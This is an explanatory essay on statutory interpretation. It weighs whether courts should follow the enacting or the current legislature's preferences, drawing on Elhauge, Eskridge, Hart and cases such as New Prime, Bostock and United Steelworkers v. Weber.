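# Whose preferences should guide the reading of an old statute: the legislature that passed it or the one sitting now?

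## What is the choice between the enacting and the current legislature?

Statutory interpretation means deciding what a legislature's written law requires in a particular case. Judges do it with binding force. The law professor Peter Strauss, in *The Common Law and Statutes*, points out that officials, lawyers and ordinary citizens do it too, often years before any judge does. For example, in 1893 Congress ordered American railroads to buy safety equipment, but the Supreme Court didn't answer central questions about that duty until 1904. By then the railroads had made nearly all of the purchases, and several elections had changed the membership of Congress.

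Such gaps in time create a problem for an honest agent, an interpreter who tries to carry out the legislature's wishes and not his or her own. The agent follows the statute's words if they settle the matter. Otherwise, the agent has to choose between the enacting legislature, which passed the statute, and the current legislature, which is in office when the agent interprets it, and the two may want different things. Each term includes any president or governor whose consent the law needed.

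Contracts rarely raise this difficulty. Einer Elhauge (2008) observes in *Statutory Default Rules* that people do not normally have to obey old contracts they never entered into, but every generation lives mainly under statutes that earlier generations passed.

### How a statute is made, and why it lasts

In the United States, a bill becomes law when majorities of the House and the Senate pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *From Slip Law to United States Code* explains that a new law may amend or repeal earlier laws or stand on its own. The official compilation prints most laws "as amended", so a single page may hold a clause from 1970 next to one from 1995. The enacting legislature is therefore the one that passed the clause in dispute.

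Unless Congress provides otherwise, a provision takes effect on enactment and stays in force, without another vote, until a later law repeals or amends it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*. The Supreme Court held in 1879 that each legislature has the same power to repeal a law as its predecessor had to enact it.

The current legislature does not necessarily approve of every law it leaves standing. *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge, 2002) gives several reasons why a legislature might keep a rule it dislikes. The issue may never reach the agenda, changing the rule may not be worth the effort of passing a new law, or one chamber may block the other. An override, which is a new statute reversing a court's reading of an earlier one, has to clear the same hurdles as any other bill. The court's reading remains in force until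 an override passes, and sometimes none does.

### Why the words run out

Lawyers have argued for decades over an imaginary rule, "No vehicles in the park". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, asks, for example, whether the rule covers bicycles, pushchairs, drones, an ambulance answering a call, or a Second World War truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial.

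Some of this is the ordinary looseness of language, but legislatures also have reasons to write loosely. General wording covers cases that nobody foresaw. Vague wording may help legislators reach a compromise, or leave the question to the agency that will enforce the law. Sometimes the drafters never thought of the situation. These origins matter because they affect whether the enacting legislature had any preference for a court to find. A legislature that overlooked drones may still have had aims that bear on them, while one that split over the question may have had no common answer.

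A statutory ambiguity, as the term is used here, is any question that remains open after the interpreter has applied his or her preferred method of finding the meaning. It covers gaps and vague terms as well as words with two senses. How many ambiguities there are therefore depends on the method, and there are three main ones:

- Textualism looks for the meaning of the words, read in context but without help from the political history behind them.
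- Intentionalism looks for what the legislators, usually the leaders responsible for the bill, actually understood the words to mean.
- Purposivism asks what problem the legislature was trying to solve and prefers the reading that helps to solve it.

Textualism and purposivism are the two main theories of statutory interpretation in American courts. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023) describes them as competing ways to keep Congress supreme in making law. Neither theory determines whether a statute should be read as of its enactment or as of today. Strauss treats that as a separate choice between a static view, on which a statute always means what it meant at adoption, and a dynamic view, on which its meaning can develop with the legal system. Either theory can be combined with either view. A static textualist asks how readers understood the words at enactment, while a dynamic textualist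 asks how a reader would understand them now, alongside the statutes passed since. A purposivist can likewise ask what the law was originally for or what function it serves today.

Each method of interpretation leaves some cases unresolved, and judges still have to decide them. Many scholars conclude that judges must then rely on their own view of what is best. Elhauge instead proposes a default rule, which settles what the text leaves open unless the legislature clearly writes otherwise. Contract law already uses such rules. If a contract doesn't specify when the buyer must pay, courts make payment due on delivery because they believe most parties would want that.

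When a statute leaves a gap, a court might follow its best estimate of what the enacting legislature would have wanted (an enactor preferences default rule). Or it might follow what the current legislature wants, where official action such as a later statute or an agency's ruling reliably shows this (a current preferences default rule). If neither legislature's wishes are clear, the court may do better to choose the reading most likely to make the legislature respond and state its wishes (a preference-eliciting default rule).

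### Facts, preferences and text

People often say that a law must "keep up with the times", and the phrase runs together three different events.

Changed facts are the easiest case. Suppose the council banned vehicles to keep the park quiet and safe, and drones later came on the market. A court can ask whether drones spoil the quiet that council wanted, without considering what the current council wants. *The Meaning of Sex*, an article on how statutory words age, applies the no-vehicles rule separately to new things and to old things that have changed. Elhauge accepts that readings may shift with the facts while the enacting legislature's preferences stay fixed. A court may even have to change its reading to stay loyal to the enacting legislature.

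If a later council amends the law to add the words "including drones", the court applies the new words, and the later council is the enacting legislature for that clause. The choice between the two legislatures arises again only when the amendment changes nearby text and leaves the disputed words alone. The amendment is then evidence of what the later council wants, and people can disagree about how much weight to give it.

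Changed preferences are the hard case because only they force a court to choose between the two legislatures. Suppose the park, the bicycles and the five words of the rule are the same, but the old council thought bicycles a nuisance and the new one wants more of them. The old council's aim doesn't support the new council's view, and the new council has passed nothing. Whichever reading the court adopts will go against what one of the councils wanted.

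In real disputes, changed facts are seldom easy to separate from changed preferences. Legislators change their minds partly because facts change, and a judge who favours a new policy can usually find some new fact to justify it. The distinction still helps to identify which part of an argument depends on whose wishes count.

### An example on a scale from 0 to 100

Suppose regulation of some subject is rated on a scale from 0, for none, to 100, for the strictest possible. A careful reader can take the words of a 1970 statute to mean 25, 45 or 65, but not 90. The 1970 legislature wanted 30, and today's legislature wants 70.

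"Wanted" is shorthand here, since a legislature has hundreds of members with mixed motives, and critics of legislative intent doubt that it has a single will. Elhauge's term "enactable preferences" is meant to avoid this objection. It refers to policy preferences that enough officials share to become law if the issue reached the agenda. So "the 1970 legislature wanted 30" means that 30 is the figure that would have made it through both chambers and past the president in 1970 if they had taken up the question.

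An honest agent picks the available reading closest to the chosen target:

| Target | Distance from 25 | Distance from 45 | Distance from 65 | Reading chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 legislature (30) | 5 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| Today's legislature (70) | 45 | 25 | 5 | 65 |

Neither legislature gets exactly what it wants. Elhauge argues that legal method normally narrows a court's options to a handful. He therefore finds it unrealistic to assume, as many economic models of judging do, that the court can choose any point on the line, including 30 or 70.

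The middle reading, 45, is nobody's favourite here, but it becomes important when the court is unsure of its target. Suppose the court cannot tell which of the three readings the 1970 legislature would have enacted, and puts the odds at 40 per cent for 65 and 30 per cent for each of the others. The likeliest single answer is 65. Now compare the expected distance between what the court picks and what the legislature wanted:

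- Choosing 65 gives 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 18.
- Choosing 45 gives 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.
- Choosing 25 gives 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 22.

The middle reading, 45, is the best choice, although it is less likely than 65 to be exactly right. Moving from 65 to 45 brings the court 20 points closer if the legislature wanted 45 or 25, and takes it 20 points further away if the legislature wanted 65. The move therefore reduces the expected distance whenever the probability of 65 is below one half. Elhauge proves the result for any three readings on a line. He does not expect judges to do this calculation, but offers it as a reason to lean towards moderate readings when no single reading is more likely than not to match the legislature's wishes. The same arithmetic applies if the court is unsure what today's legislature wants.

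Even if today's legislature wanted 90, a court following its wishes would stop at 65, the strictest reading the words allow. Only the 1970 words have gone through two chambers and a president. If today's legislature wants 90, it can pass an amendment, and the vote will test whether the support is there. A judge's guess that the amendment would pass is a poor substitute for that vote, both because the guess may be wrong and because relying on it would let a legislature undo a statute by a less exacting procedure than the one that made it. Someone who obeyed the strictest plausible reading of the 1970 words would also have had no warning of 90. The same limit applies to the old legislature's wishes. If it had privately hoped for 10, a court still could go no lower than 25.

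The example also shows how changes in facts, text and preferences differ. Suppose the 1970 legislature chose 30 because that kept some harm at a level it could accept, and the harm has since grown so that the same protection now takes 50. A court serving the 1970 legislature would then move from 25 to 45, whatever today's legislature prefers. An amendment would instead change the available readings, by adding 90 or removing 25. The original example holds the facts and the text constant, so the gap between 25 and 65 comes entirely from the change in preferences.

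### Where the positions part

The orthodox answer is the enacting legislature. According to the Congressional Research Service, the prevailing view is that judges are "faithful agents" of Congress and may not replace the enacting legislature's policy with their own. On this view, the current legislature's preferences matter only when it passes a law.

The best-known alternative takes its name from William Eskridge's *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (1987). On this view, a statute's meaning may change with its present social, political and legal context. Bell (2002) describes it as asking courts to give up the role of faithful agent and to consider also values that changed after enactment. In the example, Elhauge chooses 65, provided that official action reliably shows that the current legislature prefers 70. His unusual reason is that the enacting legislature would itself want courts to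 follow that rule. Without such evidence, he returns to 25.

Eskridge might well choose 65 too, so his view is easy to confuse with Elhauge's. But if the statute's words allowed only 25, Elhauge would stay at 25 whatever today's legislature wanted, because his rule applies only to ambiguities. He reads Eskridge as willing to let present values alter even a settled meaning. Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a federal judge, went further still and would have let courts treat outdated statutes as if they were part of the common law, the body of rules that judges make and revise.

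In another version of the example, all three readings are available again and the legislature is divided. Opinion polls show that the public favours 70, as does the lower chamber, but the upper chamber would block anything above 30. Elhauge would disregard 70 because it could not become law. He would have the court follow the latest indication of preferences that had enough support to be enacted, and if that is the 1970 statute, the answer is 25. Eskridge's approach lets the court give weight to the shift in public values despite the deadlock. Elhauge objects that this leaves the judge to decide which of the public's unenactable preferences should count.

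## Why follow the legislature that passed the statute?

The arguments for following the enacting legislature are based on how laws are made, what citizens can fairly expect of them, and what an agent owes to whoever gave the instructions. They are strong when a statute's words have a settled meaning, but somewhat weaker when the words leave a question open.

### Only the enacting legislature completed the procedure

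If a judge gives old words a new meaning because today's legislators would prefer it, a new rule takes effect without the votes the Constitution requires. This argument helped decide the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019). Dominic Oliveira drove lorries for New Prime, an interstate haulage company, under an agreement that called him an independent contractor and sent all disputes to a private arbitrator. He sued in federal court, claiming that the company in fact treated its drivers as employees and paid them less than the minimum wage. New Prime asked the court to order arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. But the Act exempts the "contracts of employment" of seamen, railway employees and other workers in interstate commerce. To many lawyers in 2019, that phrase suggested a contract between an employer and an employee. On that reading, the exemption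 would not have covered a contractor.

The Court asked what the phrase meant in 1925. Dictionaries of the time treated "employment" as more or less a synonym for work, and courts used "contract of employment" for agreements with lawyers and other independent contractors. The exemption also refers to "workers", a word that easily covers contractors. All eight justices who took part therefore agreed that the Act gave the court no power to send Oliveira to arbitration. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges who freely gave old terms new meanings would risk amending statutes without following the constitutional procedure.

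New Prime also appealed to the Act's general policy of encouraging arbitration. Gorsuch answered that a bill often passes only because of hard-fought compromises, and that a court which smooths away the exceptions to advance the main goal may undo the bargain. (William Landes and Richard Posner had argued in 1975 that such bargains are worth more if later courts keep to them.)

In *New Prime*, the evidence from 1925 mostly supported one reading. If it had been evenly divided, either reading would have been a fair reading of words Congress had passed, and the procedural argument would have given no reason to prefer one. Elhauge points out that a court filling such a gap must look outside the text whichever legislature it follows. The unwritten hopes of the 1925 legislators never passed both chambers either, so in his view, consulting evidence of what today's legislature wants bypasses the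 procedure no more than consulting evidence of what the old one wanted.

A defender of the enacting legislature can reply that the old speeches and committee reports at least accompanied a vote, and that members could have read them before voting. That is a good reason to use them as evidence of what the statute's words meant, but it doesn't make the wishes they record law.

### Rules announced in advance

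The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that a government under the rule of law must judge its citizens by rules it has already declared. People can then plan with those rules in mind, and judges have less room to bend the rules once they know who would win or lose.

The Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018). In 1937 Congress took over the railways' failing pension funds and paid for the new scheme by taxing "any form of money remuneration". Railways at the time also paid their workers in food, lodging and train tickets, which Congress left untaxed. Decades later some railways began to pay partly in stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a set price. The government argued that the options counted as money because employees could easily convert them into it.

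The government lost, by five votes to four. Gorsuch, again writing for the majority, found that in 1937 "money" ordinarily meant a medium of exchange, and that people rarely use shares to buy things. The same Congress had also passed a companion tax for workers in other industries that covered "all remuneration", including payment in any medium other than cash, so it knew how to write a broader rule. The appeals court had thought that taxing the options made practical sense. Gorsuch replied that there would be no point in writing laws down if judges could change their meaning at whim.

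The opinion contains the standard modern statement of the rule: "every statute's meaning is fixed at the time of enactment", although new applications may arise as the world changes. Electronic salary payments therefore count as money even if nobody used them in 1937. The Court repeated the statement in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

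Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in *Wisconsin Central* argued that "money" was ambiguous. He noted that workers can't hand a grocer a paycheck any more than they can hand over stock; they must deposit it first. About half of the railway's employees exercised their stock options by ticking a box. The company's agents then bought and sold the shares and paid the proceeds into the employee's bank account. Breyer thought the rest of the evidence favoured the tax.

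That disagreement affects how widely Fuller's argument applies. If the majority was right, the railways could have read the statute and known they owed nothing on the options. If Breyer was right, they couldn't have been sure, and any ruling would have surprised someone. Elhauge accepts the argument when a statute's meaning is settled but denies that anyone can reasonably rely on a meaning the statute doesn't clearly have.

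The enacting legislature still has one advantage in ambiguous cases, because its preferences no longer change, whereas the current legislature's may change at every election. If the records are good enough, a lawyer can research the politics of 1937 and find an answer that should hold for years. Elhauge's requirement of official action only partly meets this objection, because it excludes shifts in opinion polls but not later statutes or agency rules.

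Keeping to declared rules can greatly increase what a party owes. Eskridge (1994), in *Post-Enactment Legislative Signals*, describes a welder named Danny Griffin, whose employer wrongly withheld $412.50 of his wages. An old statute for seamen set the penalty at two days' pay for each day of delay. The trial court counted only the days until Griffin found other work, which made the penalty $6,881.60. In 1982 the Supreme Court applied the statute as written and counted the days until payment, which raised the penalty to $302,790.40. Eskridge doubts that Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, had much sympathy for such a windfall. He takes the case as evidence that judges will follow a clear text against their own preferences, even when they don't expect Congress to correct the result.

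### Obeying whoever gave the order

An employee who gets an unclear instruction normally asks what the person who gave it meant. By analogy, a court that serves the legislature should ask what the enacting legislature meant.

Fallon (2019), in *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle*, gives a family example that shows both the appeal and the weakness of this analogy. Two parents agree to tell their daughter Carol that she is grounded for two weeks. When Carol asks one of them whether she may still go to her music lesson, that parent can answer for both because they share an unspoken assumption that music lessons are an exception. Legislators rarely share such assumptions about a disputed clause, and some may never have read it. Fallon concludes that courts in hard cases cannot simply recover what the legislature meant, and must act as its helpmates as well as its faithful agents.

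His objection applies to today's legislature as much as to the old one, so it doesn't favour either. But it weakens the claim that a court filling a gap is carrying out an order. If the enacting legislature gave no order on the point, a court that estimates what it would have wanted is extending that legislature's influence to a question it left undecided. There may be good reasons to do that, other than obedience.

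Eskridge writes that the orthodox view stresses original expectations because lawyers are concerned for the rule of law and uneasy about unelected officials making policy. Neither concern requires a statute's meaning to stay fixed. A judge who fills a gap with the wishes of current elected representatives is also deferring to elected officials.

### Hobbes, Hart and the Witchcraft Act

The analogy with an employee also assumes that the enacting legislature still gives the orders. Thomas Hobbes rejected this idea in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined a conqueror who lets a defeated people keep its old laws. Hobbes argued that the laws now belong to the conqueror, because the lawgiver is the one "by whose authority they now continue to be laws", whoever first made them. On this view, today's legislature adopts every statute it could repeal but doesn't. The current legislature would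 then be the court's only principal, both where a statute's meaning is settled and where the statute leaves a gap.

But a legislature may leave in place a law it dislikes, as the previous section explained. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart went further in chapter 4 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he recalled that in 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act 1735. The woman, Helen Duncan, was a medium who held séances, and the Act punished people who pretended to have magical powers. The members of the Parliament that passed it were long dead, and the Parliament of 1944 had not voted on it.

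Hart argued that a Victorian statute and one passed last year have the same legal status, even before any court applies them. Judges and other officials accept a general rule that whatever Parliament enacts is law until Parliament repeals it. The rule refers to Parliament as an institution, so it covers past and future Parliaments alike, and a statute can remain law after everyone who wanted it has died. Hart therefore saw no need to suppose that the Parliament of 1944 had silently commanded obedience to an older statute.

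Hart's reply explains why Duncan's conviction could be lawful, but it doesn't settle how a judge should deal with a gap in the Act. Suppose the prosecution had charged a newspaper with unlawful fortune-telling for printing horoscopes, and the Act's wording could be read either way. The rule that makes Acts of Parliament law gives force to the words of 1735, but it doesn't settle whether the judge should estimate the wishes of the Parliament of 1735 or those of the Parliament of 1944.

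On Hart's account, an old statute's force no longer depends on anyone's will. Neither side can therefore use the easy argument that its legislature's will keeps the statute in force, whether that will was expressed at enactment or is implied by the current legislature's silence.

### When the words and the expectations disagree

"Follow the enacting legislature" can mean two things, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to separate them in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to dismiss anyone "because of" sex. Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, lost his job soon after he joined a gay softball league. Donald Zarda, a skydiving instructor, lost his job days after he mentioned that he was gay. A funeral home dismissed Aimee Stephens after she told her employer that she would begin to live and work as a woman.

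The Court ruled for the employees by six votes to three. It assumed, as the employers argued, that "sex" in 1964 meant only the biological distinction between male and female. It then asked whether each employee would still have been dismissed if only their sex had been different. An employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, has relied on sex. The 1964 meaning of the words therefore favoured the employees.

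Expectations in 1964 favoured the employers, who argued that few people then would have thought the Act covered gay or transgender workers. The Court conceded that the drafters might not have anticipated this result, but held that "the limits of the drafters' imagination" were no reason to ignore what they wrote. A court that followed the preferences of 1964 might well have reached the opposite result. The fixed-meaning rule and the enactor preferences default rule therefore differ, even though both look back to the date of enactment. The fixed-meaning rule governs how courts read the words of a statute, and the default rule applies only to questions those words leave open.

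Later enactments gave mixed evidence. In 1991 Congress loosened the Act's causation test, so an employee could win by showing that sex was one motivating factor. This favoured a broad reading but didn't mention sexual orientation. A 2009 hate-crimes law listed sexual orientation and gender identity separately from gender, which may suggest that Congress considered them distinct. Bills to ban employment discrimination based on sexual orientation passed the House in 2007 and 2019 and the Senate in 2013, but none passed both chambers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, took this record as a sign that Congress had not yet banned such discrimination. The majority refused to draw conclusions from failed bills, much as Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Johnson* in 1987, had refused to read approval into congressional silence.

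The majority found no ambiguity in the statute, so on its view Elhauge's rule would not have applied. If the statute had been ambiguous, the three votes would have been weak evidence under his test, because each shows support in only one chamber.

### Old purposes and new facts

Courts that follow the enacting legislature still have to decide whether a statute covers things that legislature never saw. British judges use the "always speaking" principle. Tax Journal's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC* describes it as reading a statute in light of later changes, including those nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In 2003, for example, the House of Lords held that a 1990 Act on human embryos covered embryos made by a cloning technique unknown to Parliament when it passed the Act. Lord Bingham explained the limit by saying that a court can't apply an old Act about dogs to cats, but can apply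 it to an animal that people have since come to regard as a dog.

The UK Supreme Court's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* (2023) tested that limit. British law had long applied a zero rate of value added tax to newspapers to promote literacy, spread knowledge and support informed public debate. News Corp, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, argued that the zero rate also covered its digital editions between 2010 and 2016. A tribunal found that their content was the same as the printed content or very similar, and the old purpose seemed to apply equally to them.

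The first tribunal ruled against News Corp, the second ruled for it, and the Court of Appeal and the UK Supreme Court ruled against it. European Union law, which applied at the time, required British courts to read such exemptions strictly and barred new zero rates after 1975. The Supreme Court explained in its summary that printed newspapers are goods and digital editions are services, a difference of kind. Given the constraints of EU law, the judges would not read the old word "newspapers" to cover both. The government had extended the zero rate to digital newspapers from May 2020, but the order didn't apply to the earlier years in dispute.

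When the principle does apply, the court still follows the legislature that passed the Act, as it would in applying the park rule to drones. Sometimes the enacting legislature chooses words whose meaning it expects courts to develop, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in a separate opinion in *New Prime*. Her examples included the ban on "restraint of trade" in the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. Congress meant the content of that ban to change over time.

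A judge who applies a statute's old meaning to new circumstances must decide how broadly to describe that meaning. William Popkin's 2025–2026 supplement to *Statutory Interpretation* compares two rulings from May 2025 on the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The Act lets the president detain and remove citizens of a foreign nation that makes an "invasion or predatory incursion" into the United States. Both courts had to decide whether it covered members of a Venezuelan gang. A district court in Texas studied records from 1780 to 1820, found that these words usually referred to attacks by military forces, and ruled that the Act did not apply. Twelve days later, a district court in Pennsylvania asked whether people in 1798 would have seen such a gang as making a predatory incursion, and decided that they would.

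Both courts claimed to follow the meaning of 1798. Popkin explains that the difficulty lies in how generally a judge should describe that meaning. If the description is too narrow, the statute covers little beyond what the legislature that passed it had in mind, and if it is too broad, it hardly constrains the judge. The fixed-meaning rule doesn't settle how general the description should be, so a judge's own preferences, or those of the government of the day, can influence the reading without anyone admitting it.

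### Serving the old legislature while avoiding an override

Even a judge who cares only about the enacting legislature's wishes may have to consider the current legislature, because a reading that the current legislature will replace does little to carry out those wishes. In 1992 the political scientists John Ferejohn and Barry Weingast described such a judge, who tries to follow those wishes as closely as possible but knows that Congress may override the ruling.

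On the scale from the previous section, the words of the 1970 statute allow readings of 25, 45 and 65, and the 1970 legislature wanted 30. Today's two chambers have different preferences, and each supports any bill that would bring the law closer to its own. To keep the example simple, assume that the president signs whatever both chambers pass and that passing a bill takes no time or effort.

If one chamber wants 60 and the other 80, both would like to raise a reading of 25 or 45, so they would pass a new law. They can't agree to change 65, because the first chamber would want to lower it and the second to raise it. If the chambers instead want 40 and 80, a reading of 45 also stands because it lies between them.

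| Reading | Distance from the 1970 legislature's 30 | Chambers at 60 and 80 | Chambers at 40 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | Override | Override |
| 45 | 15 | Override | Survives |
| 65 | 35 | Survives | Survives |

The agent therefore picks 65 in the first case, since it is the only reading that today's legislature would not override. In the second case, both 45 and 65 would stand, and the agent picks 45 because it is closer to 30. An agent who ignored the risk of an override would pick 25 both times. The agent who picks 65 considers today's legislature only because it can pass a new law, not because the agent thinks it has any right to get what it wants.

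Much depends on how likely an override is. Elhauge objects that models of this kind usually assume judges know exactly what legislators want, and he puts the overall odds of an override at only 6 to 8 per cent. In the earlier example, with chambers at 40 and 80, if the court picks 25 and an override follows, the new law must lie between 40 and 55, because the first chamber would reject anything further from 40 than 25 is. Even if the new law lands at 55, 25 points from what the 1970 legislature wanted, an 8 per cent chance of an override makes the expected distance 0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × 25 = 6.6. That is less than the certain distance of 15 if the court chooses 45.

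With chambers at 60 and 80, the worst override would produce a law of 80, which is 50 points away. The expected distance from choosing 25 is then 0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × 50 = 8.6, against 35 for the safe reading. An override would be more likely than average when both chambers dislike a ruling this much. But even on these worst-case assumptions, the chance of an override would have to exceed one half in the first calculation, and two thirds in the second, for the agent to do better by giving up 25.

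## What is Eskridge's dynamic statutory interpretation, and whose preferences does it follow?

William Eskridge began his 1987 article by observing that American judges normally consider later rulings, changes in related law, and present conditions when they apply the Constitution or an old common-law precedent. Many of the same judges believed that a statute's meaning should depend only on its text and the history of its enactment. Eskridge saw no good reason to treat statutes so differently.

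Under Eskridge's dynamic statutory interpretation, a judge gives some weight to the preferences of the enacting legislature, some to those of the current legislature, and some to public values that neither legislature has written into law. How much each counts depends on the case.

### How the weights shift

Eskridge's judge looks at a statute from three perspectives:

- The textual perspective takes in the words themselves, which limit the readings open to the judge.
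- The historical perspective takes in what the enacting legislature expected, including the compromises it made to get the bill passed.
- The evolutive perspective takes in what has happened to the statute since, and how society and the surrounding law have changed.

The more detailed the wording, the more the text counts. History counts for more when the statute is recent and its makers left a clear record of what they expected. The evolutive perspective counts for more as circumstances change, and Eskridge gives more weight to changes in public values than to changes in facts. A judge who serves only the enacting legislature would give more weight to changes in facts.

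At one extreme, a statute is recent and detailed, and its text and history point to the same answer. The judge gives that answer, whatever has become popular since. At the other extreme, a statute is old and vague, and events have not gone as its makers expected, so the judge relies mainly on present policies and conditions. Age matters because circumstances have usually changed more since an old law was passed, and because new situations keep creating gaps that its makers had no chance to fill.

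Cases are hardest when a clear text, or strong evidence of what the legislature expected, conflicts with compelling present values. Eskridge's 1987 article treats a clear text as normally the most important consideration but allows exceptions, such as when following it would have highly unreasonable results. *Just Do It! Eskridge's Critical Pragmatic Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, Michell's 1996 review of Eskridge's 1994 book, describes a more cautious theory, in which a clear text backed by the legislative history prevails despite later social and legal change. Elhauge thinks Eskridge would let present values alter even a settled meaning, which describes the exceptions, while Michell describes the normal case.

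### What judges do and what they should do

Eskridge's book, also called *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, also argues that in practice, readings of statutes change with new political alignments, interpreters and ideologies. According to Michell, most of the pressure for change comes from litigants, interest groups, agencies and lower courts, which develop new readings long before a supreme court considers them.

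American labour law has a good example. The Clayton Act of 1914 protected some strikes and boycotts from federal injunctions, but in 1921 the Supreme Court limited that protection to workers in a dispute with their own employer. In 1932 Congress passed a law that restricted injunctions far more broadly, without changing the wording of the 1914 act. The government later prosecuted leaders of the carpenters' union over a strike and boycott against the brewer Anheuser-Busch. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Court read the 1914 act in light of the 1932 law and ruled that the union's conduct was not a crime, although the 1932 law dealt only with injunctions. The 1914 wording therefore protected conduct in 1941 that it had not protected in 1921.

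In *The Dynamic Theorization of Statutory Interpretation*, his closing response to a symposium on his work, Eskridge writes that judges and agencies will interpret statutes dynamically whatever method they use, but that their readings can still be criticized. He faults the Supreme Court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist for being too dynamic, as when it rewrote texts that reflected recent legislative compromises or overrode an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

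A defender of fixed meaning can therefore accept nearly all of Eskridge's history. If readings change even when judges try to keep them fixed, that may be a reason to try harder. Letting present values count needs a separate justification, and Michell finds Eskridge's weak. Eskridge calls his position critical pragmatism, by which he means that judges should learn from several political theories, distrust all of them, and consider the practical consequences of each reading. Michell objects that judges need firmer guidance because they have to give reasons.

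### How much authority the current legislature has

Eskridge came closest to a direct answer in "Spinning Legislative Supremacy" (1989). He argued that legislative supremacy, which lawyers commonly take to mean obedience to the legislature that drafted the statute, also includes deference to the current legislature. He calls the judge a relational agent, someone with a long-term duty to use his or her best efforts towards a goal.

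Suppose a charity's trustees tell a manager to buy heating fuel every autumn from "a suitable supplier", and then retire. Their successors never mention fuel, but they start buying everything else locally. An agent who works only for the retired trustees would try to recall which suppliers they liked. A relational agent would also consider that the new trustees buy locally. If the instruction had named a supplier, the relational agent would normally keep using that supplier until the new trustees changed the instruction.

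In *Against Constitutional Mainstreaming*, Ross (2011) describes the court in dynamic theory as a junior partner to the current legislature, attentive to its policies and where they are heading. But in one common version of the theory, judges also draw public values from the Constitution, statutes and the common law, and rank constitutional values above statutory ones.

That ranking can lead a court away from what the current legislature wants. In *Bartlett v. Strickland* (2009), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Voting Rights Act sometimes required states to draw districts in which minority voters were fewer than half but could elect their preferred candidate with some white support. Congress's concern for fair representation when it renewed part of the Act in 2006 favoured a broad reading. The Court's recent constitutional rulings had stressed colour-blindness, which favoured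 a narrow reading, and a slim majority chose that one. Ross points out that such constitutional values often change because the Court's membership changes, without any shift in public opinion. He thinks judges should look first to the values in recent statutes, which would bring dynamic theory much closer to following the current legislature's preferences.

Eskridge also recommends several presumptions for ambiguous statutes. According to Michell, these include favouring individual rights, protecting disadvantaged groups, reading special-interest statutes narrowly, and deciding close cases against the politically stronger side, because that side can more easily get the legislature to correct the result. The current legislature may disagree with all of these presumptions. For example, a legislature friendly to a powerful industry would presumably prefer the industry to win close cases.

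Under Eskridge's theory, the current legislature has complete authority when it passes a new law. When the text of an old statute is unclear and circumstances have departed from the original expectations, the current legislature's policies carry substantial weight, but a judge may weigh them against other public values. The judge does not have to show that today's legislature would enact the chosen reading.

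### Ships and precedents

T. Alexander Aleinikoff's *Updating Statutory Interpretation* (1988) contrasts two models of reading statutes. In the "archeological" model, the judge tries to recover the meaning that the enacting legislature gave the statute. Aleinikoff preferred a "nautical" model, in which a statute is like a ship that its builders designed and later crews steer. On this view, a judge should read an old statute as if the legislature had passed it yesterday and try to make sense of it alongside today's laws.

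Aleinikoff's approach differs from predicting what today's legislature would do. On the scale from 0 to 100, the words of the 1970 statute allow readings of 25, 45 and 65. Aleinikoff's judge asks which reading fits best with the rest of present law. Elhauge's judge needs evidence that today's two chambers and president favour a higher figure. The two judges could disagree if a reading of 65 suited the surrounding law but one chamber would block it.

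Guido Calabresi's *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982) is about statutes that have become obsolete even though their meaning is clear. He noted that legislatures pass far more laws than they can keep up to date. He proposed that courts should be able to revise or discard an old statute that no longer fits the surrounding law or no longer has majority support, as they would an old precedent. The legislature could still pass the statute again. This would shift the burden of overcoming legislative inertia from people who want to change the old law to people who want to keep it.

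Calabresi wanted courts to use this power openly rather than update a law by straining its words. A judge in his system could admit that the statute means 25 and refuse to apply it. Eskridge's judge would normally have to apply 25 or find a real ambiguity.

### The training places at Gramercy

Eskridge tested his theory on *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Until 1974, Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, hired skilled craftworkers only if they already had experience. Craft unions had long kept Black workers out, so few had that experience. Black people made up 39 per cent of the local workforce, but only five of the plant's 273 craftworkers were Black.

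In 1974 Kaiser and the steelworkers' union agreed to train production workers for these jobs. They reserved half of the training places for Black workers until the Black share of craftworkers roughly matched the Black share of the local workforce. The plant chose seven Black and six white trainees in the first year. It turned down Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than any of the Black trainees, and he sued.

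Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any individual because of" race in admission to a training programme. Under another clause, Title VII does not "require" employers to give preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance. In the 1964 debates, the bill's supporters repeatedly answered the charge that it would lead to quotas. Senators Joseph Clark and Clifford Case, who managed Title VII on the Senate floor, circulated a memorandum stating that an employer would not be obliged, "or indeed permitted", to prefer Black applicants for future vacancies.

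The Supreme Court upheld the plan by five votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had passed Title VII mainly to open jobs to Black workers, and that it would be ironic if the same law banned a voluntary effort to do so. He also noted that Congress had said the law did not "require" preferences, but had not written "require or permit". Rehnquist, then an associate justice, replied in dissent that the ban on discrimination already forbade preferences, and quoted the congressional debates at length.

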